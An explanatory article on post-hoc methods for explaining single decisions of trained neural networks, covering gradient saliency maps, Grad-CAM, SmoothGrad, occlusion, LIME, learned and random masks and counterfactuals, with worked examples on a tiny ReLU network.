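# Post-hoc explanation of individual decisions by trained neural networks

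## What it means to explain one decision of a trained network

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network's decision is an account, computed after training, of why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. The input might be a chest X-ray, a loan application or a board-game position, and the output a diagnosis, a credit score or a move. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data, but nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to output (called the network's policy in research on game-playing systems). So a doctor who wants to know why the network classified an X-ray as "malignant" cannot look up the reason. Someone has to reconstruct it from the trained network, and researchers have proposed many competing ways to do that.

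### Weights, activations, logits and gradients

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in a sequence of layers. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

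The weights are the multipliers in those sums. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and then they stay fixed. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) counts 62 million parameters in AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by current standards. An activation is the value that one unit takes on one input, so a second X-ray produces different activations with the same weights.

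The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A fixed formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If "boat" has a logit of 2 and "car" a logit of 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the "car" logit falls to −1, the probability of "boat" rises to 0.95, even though the "boat" logit hasn't changed. Explaining a probability therefore differs slightly from explaining a logit, so it helps to check which one a method explains.

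The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of rates, one for each input feature (a pixel, a word, an entry on the loan form). Each rate is how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights rather than its input. Montavon and colleagues point out that the gradient with respect to the input tells a user what would make a picture more or less of a car, not what makes it a car.

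A network's inner parameters, its weights, cannot by themselves explain why one X-ray was classified as malignant and another as healthy, because they are the same for both. An instance-based analysis of the internals instead uses the activations and gradients that the weights produce on one input. Studying the weights directly makes more sense for general questions. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique that switches off as many weights as possible while preserving performance on some subset of the data. This identifies weights that matter for a whole subtask, without giving any single input a special role.

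### Kinds of explanation

An alternative to post-hoc explanation is intrinsic interpretability, in which someone designs or trains a model so that the explanation is part of how it computes its output. A decision tree is the classic example. A lender's tree might check income, then debt, then years at the current address, and the branches an application follows are both the computation and its explanation. With neural networks, designers usually constrain only part of the architecture this way.

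Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe the two approaches as schools with incompatible beliefs. One school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained. The other holds that black-box models can be explained too, though this may be hard, and that they will always be more widely applicable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), notes two practical advantages of post-hoc methods: they leave the model's performance unchanged, and investigators can apply them after a model has already done harm. The standing objection is that nothing in the design of an ordinary network guarantees that a post-hoc explanation is true of it. Designing a model to be interpretable does not guarantee this either, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,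 insist that claims of inherent interpretability should have to pass the same tests as any others.

It is also unclear which models count as interpretable. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning and that papers use it for several different things. It may mean that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive sense, that the training procedure is well understood, or merely that someone can produce useful explanations afterwards. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A very deep decision tree can be harder to step through than a compact neural network. The coefficients of a linear model look easy to read, yet the one that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.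 Zhang and colleagues use a definition under which a deep decision tree is interpretable, and so is the source code of Linux, however overwhelming a developer may find it. The dispute is partly about words, but calling a model interpretable conveys little unless the speaker specifies the sense.

Explanations also differ in whether they cover the output for a single input, everything the model has learned about one class, or the whole model. To explain the class "boat", a researcher might search for the image that gives the highest possible "boat" score. To explain the score for one photograph of a boat, the researcher would instead give every pixel a number for its contribution. These numbers are called a feature attribution, or a heatmap when drawn over the image. Lipton cautions that a gradient heatmap holds only for its own input, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different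 map. In a linear model, by contrast, each coefficient is the same for all inputs.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Some use gradients or activations, which require access to the network's internals. Others only submit inputs and read outputs, which is all an outsider can do when a company offers its model through a web service. These are often slow because each altered input requires a separate run of the network, whereas a gradient requires one backward pass. The table gives an example for each combination.

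| Origin of the explanation | What it explains | Access it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | One output | Internals | Compute the gradient of the "boat" score and draw it over the photograph |
| Post-hoc | One output | Inputs and outputs | Cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record the change in the score |
| Post-hoc | Whole model or class | Internals | Follow gradients to the image with the highest "boat" score |
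| Post-hoc | Whole model or class | Inputs and outputs | Fit a small decision tree to the network's answers on many inputs |
| Intrinsic | One output | The model itself | Read off the branches that one loan application follows in a decision tree |
| Intrinsic | Whole model or class | The model itself | Read the entire tree |

Here, "instance-based explanation" means an explanation of the output for one given instance, as does "local explanation". Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) use the term in this sense in *P2ExNet* when they call heatmap methods instance-based. But the term also suggests explaining an output by pointing to training examples. Lipton describes a 1999 method of this kind, which finds the training cases whose hidden-layer activations are nearest to those of a new case. The doctor then learns that the tumour was classified as malignant because it resembles these other tumours.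 Related methods estimate which training examples most influenced a prediction.

A list of similar patients answers a different question from a heatmap. A heatmap is meant to show what in this X-ray led to the output, but a doctor given the list still has to guess in which respect the patients are similar. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations based on training examples. Mercier and colleagues classify the influence of training samples as an explanation of the whole model, whereas Madsen, Reddy and Chandar classify it as an explanation of a single prediction.

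### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can convince people even when it is wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much earlier work had conflated the two.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model describes the strategy in words. The second model is trained on human players' explanations, so its training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would say. The training doesn't check whether those sentences describe why the first model acted, so one would need other evidence to know whether they do.

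How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious.

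One might hope to detect unfaithful explanations by seeing whether people work better with them. A thought experiment from the same paper shows why this fails. Suppose a system highlights words in a text as the grounds for a model's answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users will soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, and their results will improve. Yet every highlight is false, by design. (The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect.)

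Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations is no better, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This seems right for ordinary networks, but it is less compelling when a researcher has planted a shortcut in a model and so already knows part of how it works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that a person can understand is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews and still fail at question answering. This standard is sensible, but in 2020 they left it to the field to work out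 how to measure faithfulness by degree.

### A network small enough to work by hand

It would be natural to think that the whole difficulty lies in not knowing what goes on inside a large network. A very small one suggests otherwise. It has two input features and a single hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The hidden unit subtracts both features from 1 and applies the ReLU. The output is 1 minus that unit's activation. As long as neither feature is negative, the network adds the two features and caps the sum at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows a network that levels off in this way, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a version with one feature, 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

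Let the input be (2, 1). Describing what the features contributed also requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. A baseline is an input that represents the absence of the cause, such as an all-black image for an object classifier. Here the baseline is (0, 0).

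At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1, so the hidden unit's activation is 1 and the output is 0. At the input, the ReLU receives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the activation is 0 and the output is 1. The weights are the same in both cases.

The gradient also varies with the input. At (0.2, 0.3) the output is 0.5, and a small increase in either feature raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient is 1 for each feature. At (2, 1) the output has levelled off and the gradient is 0 for each. The hidden unit still matters there, because its activation of 0 makes the output 1. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) makes the general point that a ReLU can carry information even when it is not firing.

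So the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. How much of that 1 should x1 get, and how much x2?

Several answers look reasonable even though the mechanism is fully known. One could give x1 two thirds of the credit, since it is twice as large as x2, or give each feature half, since either alone would have been enough to bring the output to 1. One could also give neither any credit, since setting either feature to 0 while leaving the other in place does not change the output, but then nothing accounts for the 1. Sundararajan and colleagues met a similar problem with a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), one attribution method gave all the credit to the first feature and another split it equally. They preferred the first method on other grounds, but wrote that choosing between the two results on this example seemed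 "somewhat subjective".

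## Heatmaps from gradients and activations (2010–2017)

The earliest heatmap methods for neural networks computed the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature and treated the features with the largest gradients as the important ones. They did not try to divide the output among the features. Later methods in the same family altered the backward pass or used the activations of a late layer, largely to get clearer pictures.

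### Input gradients

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input. A positive entry means a small increase in that feature would raise the probability. Their experiments did not use neural networks, but the definition works for any model whose output has a gradient.

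Their most detailed test came from drug discovery. A statistical classifier predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures, and they computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were harmful, and nine of these tended to have positive gradients. All five substructures known to counteract the harm had negative gradients. The epoxide substructure usually makes a compound mutagenic, but it doesn't have this effect in steroids, and in almost all steroids its gradient was just below zero. A single ranking of substructures for the whole model would have hidden this exception. The agreement with chemistry supports the model and the gradients together, but a disagreement would not have shown which of the two was wrong.

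Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They began with a linear model, which gives an image I the score w·I + b for class c. There, the size of each weight in w is the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to one particular image I0, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

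S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I0

One backward pass computes all of w. It starts with a signal of 1 at the score of the chosen class and carries it back towards the input, multiplying by the weight of each connection and adding the results where connections meet. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the unit was active on this input and becomes 0 otherwise. For the network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at the input (0.2, 0.3), the signal starts at 1 and becomes −1 at the minus sign in front of the ReLU. The ReLU's input is 0.5, so it is active and the −1 passes through. The minus signs in front of x1 and x2 then turn it into 1 for each feature.

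Turning these numbers into a picture requires further choices. Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels, which discards the sign. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that this often helps because brightening a ball may lower the "ball" score against a bright background and raise it against a dark one. They also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

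Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, a system names the object in a photograph and draws a box around it, with five attempts per image. They took the top 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm then used these samples to separate the object from the background. The error was 46.4%, although the network was trained without boxes. The challenge winner, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%. Large gradients therefore tend to fall on the object. The result is weaker evidence about individual pixels, since the box also depended on the segmentation algorithm, and an accurate box would not show whether the classifier had relied on the background.

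### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular hidden unit. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Many networks then shrink the maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Deconvolution runs these operations in reverse. It first sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study. Then, layer by layer, it puts values back where the maxima had been, sets negative values to zero and applies the same filters flipped, until it reaches the pixels.

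Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it if the signal itself is negative, regardless of the unit's input. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which lets the signal through only if both the unit's input and the signal are positive. The table lists the possible cases.

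| Input to the ReLU on the way up | Signal arriving on the way back | Backpropagation passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues note that neither altered rule computes a true gradient. In the small network, the signal reaching the ReLU at (0.2, 0.3) is −1, so both rules replace it with 0 and give each feature 0, where the true gradient is 1. They also give each feature 0 at every other input. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, which used a variant of guided backpropagation in 2023, states that a pixel stands out only if a path of active units links it to the output and every derivative along the path is positive. A path with two negative derivatives also raises the output, but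 guided backpropagation leaves it out.

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to visualise the first two layers of a leading ImageNet classifier. They found filters that missed the middle range of spatial frequencies, and artefacts from moving the filters in steps that were too large. They made the first-layer filters smaller and halved the step, and the top-5 classification error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. This is good evidence that the pictures help engineers debug a network, but it does not show that they explain single decisions. In one of the paper's own examples, a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, while occlusion (covering parts of the image) showed that the classifier depended most on the wheel.

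Springenberg and colleagues supported guided backpropagation only with pictures, which were sharper than those from alternative methods. Sharpness is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the network, and later randomisation tests checked whether such maps depend on the trained weights at all.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". Maps this similar cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

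Class activation mapping, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, produces a separate map for each class, but it needs a network with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces several feature maps, and A_k(i, j) is the activation of map k at position (i, j). The network averages each map over its Z positions to get a single number F_k. The score for class c is a weighted sum of these numbers:

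F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

S_c = Σ_k w_kc F_k

Substituting the first line into the second and swapping the order of the sums gives:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_kc A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets is the class activation map. Its average over all positions equals the score, apart from any constant term, so the map exactly divides the rest of the score among positions in the last convolutional layer. Each of those positions depends on a whole region of the photograph, and the grid is coarse (14 by 14 in two of the networks), so the enlarged map shows only roughly which pixels mattered.

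Most networks of the time had different final layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace them and retrain. This usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Their best localisation error was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for gradient maps and 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes. Part of the gain came from a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes, without which the error was 42.9%.

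Grad-CAM removes the need to retrain:

1. Backpropagate from the logit y_c to the last convolutional layer, which gives a gradient ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j) for every position of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, α_kc = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights, Σ_k α_kc A_k.
4. Apply a ReLU, so that only positive values remain.

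If the network has the ending that Zhou and colleagues require, every gradient in map k equals w_kc/Z, and the first three steps reproduce the class activation map up to a constant factor. Suppose there are two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. The first has a 4 in the top left corner, the second has a 2 in the bottom right, and all other values are 0. With weights of 3 and −1 for "cat", the score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The Grad-CAM weights are 0.75 and −0.25, so the weighted sum is 3 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right, which add up to the score of 2.5. The final ReLU then changes the −0.5 to 0, so the map no longer shows that something in the bottom right counted against "cat". In networks with other endings, the gradients differ from position to position and step 2 averages them, so the map may not add up to the score even before the ReLU.

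Selvaraju and colleagues justified the ReLU by showing that top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without it. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for locating objects, but an explanation of the class score should arguably include the evidence against the class, which the ReLU removes.

The main localisation test of Grad-CAM used VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Grad-CAM had a single-attempt localisation error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for gradient maps, with no loss of classification accuracy. The researchers also showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. With guided backpropagation, the workers were right 44.44% of the time, which suggests that those maps contained almost no information about the class. Multiplying the same maps by Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61.23%.

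In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores meant a preference for VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with the combined maps and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone, so most of the preference was present without Grad-CAM.

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared each method's heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. That conclusion holds only if occlusion is the right reference. Even then, with a correlation of 0.254, Grad-CAM and occlusion maps can still differ considerably in which parts of an image they mark as important.

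A more useful demonstration involved a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to discover that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, though rebalancing might well have helped without any heatmap.

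They also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still located the animals, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But the network now assigned both animals very low probabilities, so a map for "cat" can correctly locate the cat without explaining why the network chose "airliner".

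### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues traced this to gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved gradually from one image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and plotted the gradient for a single pixel along the way. It swung sharply, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. The gradient at one exact image may therefore be close to an accident, and they proposed averaging over its neighbours instead:

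SmoothGrad map = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), with fresh Gaussian noise in each of n copies

Here M_c is the ordinary gradient map. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies changed the pictures little. The same averaging can be applied to guided backpropagation and other gradient methods, but each copy requires a backward pass.

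The evidence was again visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. They had no ground truth to check against, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would make the maps look better but reduce how much they explain.

Researchers were still refining the method in 2024. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain values outside the valid input range, and that these copies add their own noise to the map. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) presents a theory of why adding noise to the input removes noise from the map.

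### Saturation

At (2, 1), the small network's output has levelled off, so both gradients are 0, even though the two features together raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient is correct, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1.

This problem is known as saturation, and Baehrens and colleagues had already described a version of it. The class probability can reach its maximum at a point in the middle of a cluster, where the gradient is therefore zero. They suggested using second derivatives to find the directions in which the probability falls fastest, but conceded that this fails where the output is completely flat, as it is at (2, 1).

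The refinements do not help here either. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation give 0, as they do everywhere in this network. Grad-CAM, applied to the hidden unit, also gives 0 because it multiplies a gradient of −1 by an activation of 0. SmoothGrad could in principle give a nonzero value if the noise pushed x1 + x2 below 1. But with a standard deviation of 0.4 for each feature (20% of a range from 0 to 2), this would happen in only about one noisy copy in 5,000.

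Saturation is especially a problem because it can occur when the evidence is strongest. An X-ray with several clear signs of a tumour could produce smaller gradients than a doubtful one, because no small change would alter the result. To give the features any credit, a method has to compare the input with one that differs more. Occlusion does this by covering part of the image, and integrated gradients does it by following a path from a baseline to the input.

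## Changing the input and watching the output (2013–2019)

Anyone who can run a network can change part of an input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. This needs no gradients, and the change can be large enough to affect an output that no longer responds to small changes. The investigator has to decide which parts to change, how many altered inputs to try and what to replace the original values with.

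### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In the examples they show, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the object. They also recorded the top-scoring class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, this was "pomeranian" at most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

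In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64×64-pixel square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which takes 441 runs of the network for a 224×224-pixel image.

The small network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows what occlusion can miss. The input is again (2, 1), and occluding a feature means setting it to 0.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

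If an input contains two redundant features, either of which is enough to raise the network's output by 1, occluding one at a time doesn't change the output. Each feature therefore gets a score of 0, although occluding both lowers the output by 1. The same could happen with an X-ray that shows two separate signs of a tumour. Hiding either sign alone would barely change the output, so the heatmap would be blank in both places.

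Removing features in pairs would solve the problem here, but a larger input may contain three or more redundant signs. A photograph divided into a 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells and over 500 trillion combinations of any size. Nobody can test them all, so later methods either sample combinations at random or search for a single informative one.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random groups of features and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a photograph, the procedure is as follows:

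1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. A list z′ of ones and zeros then describes any altered version: 1 if a superpixel is present, 0 if it is greyed out.
2. Pick a random number of superpixels to keep, choose them at random, grey out the rest and run the network on the result. Do this N times.
3. Give each altered image z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
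4. Choose K superpixels with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then find the coefficients w for those K that minimise Σ π(z) [f(z) − w·z′]².

The coefficients are the explanation. For text, words take the place of superpixels. With N = 5,000, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest (a collection of decision trees). Explaining one from Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

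The small network has only four combinations, so no sampling is necessary. If all four count equally and the linear model includes a constant term, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5z′1 + 0.5z′2. Each feature gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a total. LIME can therefore give credit to redundant features, because some of its samples remove both. But the fit is only approximate, since it predicts 1.25 for the original input, where the true output is 1, and 0.25 with both features removed, where the true output is 0.

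The proximity weights change this answer considerably. If D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, each coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.27 with σ = 1, and to 0.02 with σ = 0.5. The narrower setting gives almost no weight to the one combination with both features missing, so the saturation problem returns. The explanation therefore depends on the user's choice of σ, and the network doesn't determine which value is right.

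Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) make a related objection in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and an input may lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its region, so no single sampling distance suits every input. Within a region, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the input. With d input features, this function has d + 1 unknowns, and their alternative, OpenAPI, determines them exactly from enough predictions in the same region. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that would take more than 150,000 runs of the network. The resulting weights are exact but describe only one region, and on the flat part of the small network they would still be 0.

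Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of superpixels can explain why, since the colour is everywhere. They tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. This is good evidence that sampling combinations helps, although a short list of weighted words suits such models much better than it suits a deep network.

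For their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it classified an animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

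The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second change is large and suggests that LIME can reveal a shortcut to people who know what shortcuts are. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. This shortcut was also easy for LIME to reveal, since snow fills whole superpixels.

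### Prediction difference analysis

Greying out a patch gives it one particular appearance, whereas the aim is to find out what the classifier would do if it did not know what was there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted a method from 2008 that averages the prediction over many possible contents of the patch:

p(c | x without patch) = Σ p(patch | rest of x) · p(c | rest of x, patch)

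The score of a patch is the resulting change in the log odds of the class:

score = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without patch), where odds = p/(1 − p)

If removing a patch lowers the probability of "boat" from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the score is 2. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class.

Zintgraf and colleagues removed every 10-by-10 patch in turn and gave each pixel the average score of the patches that contained it. They drew ten replacements for each patch, using either marginal or conditional sampling. Marginal sampling copies the patch at the same position in other images. Conditional sampling draws from a simple statistical model of how pixels relate to their neighbours, so that the replacement fits its surroundings. In their examples, conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object.

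Under conditional sampling, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and its surroundings do not predict it. The resulting map can therefore miss patches that the classifier uses. For example, if a classifier relies on blue sky to recognise a balloon, the sampler will replace each patch of sky with more blue sky, and the sky will score close to 0.

The method can explain a class's logit (its score before softmax) as well as its probability. For one photograph of elephants, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. Their maps looked similar for the logits but differed for the probabilities, and the probability maps showed that the network ranked one kind first because of the ears.

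A 224-by-224-pixel image has 46,225 patch positions, so taking ten samples at each requires running the network about 462,000 times. Zintgraf and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Even with this much computation, the method can miss evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the image, because it removes only one small patch at a time.

### Learned masks

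Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the class score collapse. A mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel as it is and 0 replaces it completely. If Φ(x; m) is the masked image, the search minimises

λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The first term is a penalty for deleting pixels and the second is the score that remains. In the small network, with deleted features set to 0, the sum is 1 (the full output) if the mask deletes neither feature and 2λ if it deletes both. If it deletes only one, the sum is λ + 1, which is never the lowest. So the best mask deletes both features if λ is below 0.5 and neither if λ is above 0.5. The search can therefore find redundant features together, but only if the penalty is low enough.

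Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps of gradient descent, each requiring a backward pass through the network. Their method therefore needs access to its internals, although anyone can check the resulting edit to the input. The gradient is 0 at the unmasked input (2, 1), so a search starting there would never move. Fong and Vedaldi instead started with a circular mask that already removed 99% of the score.

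With the objective above, the search often found masks that exploited quirks of the network to lower the score without hiding the object. One mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, for a photograph of a pole, added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole uncovered. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi made the masks coarse, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifted the mask slightly at random during the search.

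The resulting masks could be tested by blurring parts of the image. For an image classified as "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the expected jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar did. In a photograph of a truck, a rival heatmap method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850. The masks also led, on average, to smaller boxes than rival methods did when the boxes had to suppress the score by a given amount once blurred. This result is less impressive, since the method searches for almost exactly such regions.

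### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), by Petsiuk and colleagues, also removes parts of the image in random combinations, but it doesn't fit a model to the results. The score of a pixel u is the average output over the masks M that keep it:

S(u) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1 ]

Here x ⊙ M is the image with each pixel multiplied by its mask value. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid whose cells are 1 or 0 with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it at random, which avoids sharp edges. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, so the description as an average holds exactly only without the enlargement, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier.

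In the small network, the output is 1 whenever x1 or x2 is present, so each scores 1. A third feature with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over the four combinations of x1 and x2. Only differences between pixels' RISE scores are therefore informative. The average output when x1 is absent is 0.5, and subtracting this from x1's score gives 0.5, the same as the unweighted linear fit.

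RISE includes a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet-50 also gave "cow" as an answer. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep. It also reports that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects in the image differ in size, because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

### Counterfactual explanations

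None of these maps would tell a rejected loan applicant what to do differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling the applicant about a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a statement, they look for an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and brings the output close to a target y′. For a given λ, the search minimises

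λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This choice favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

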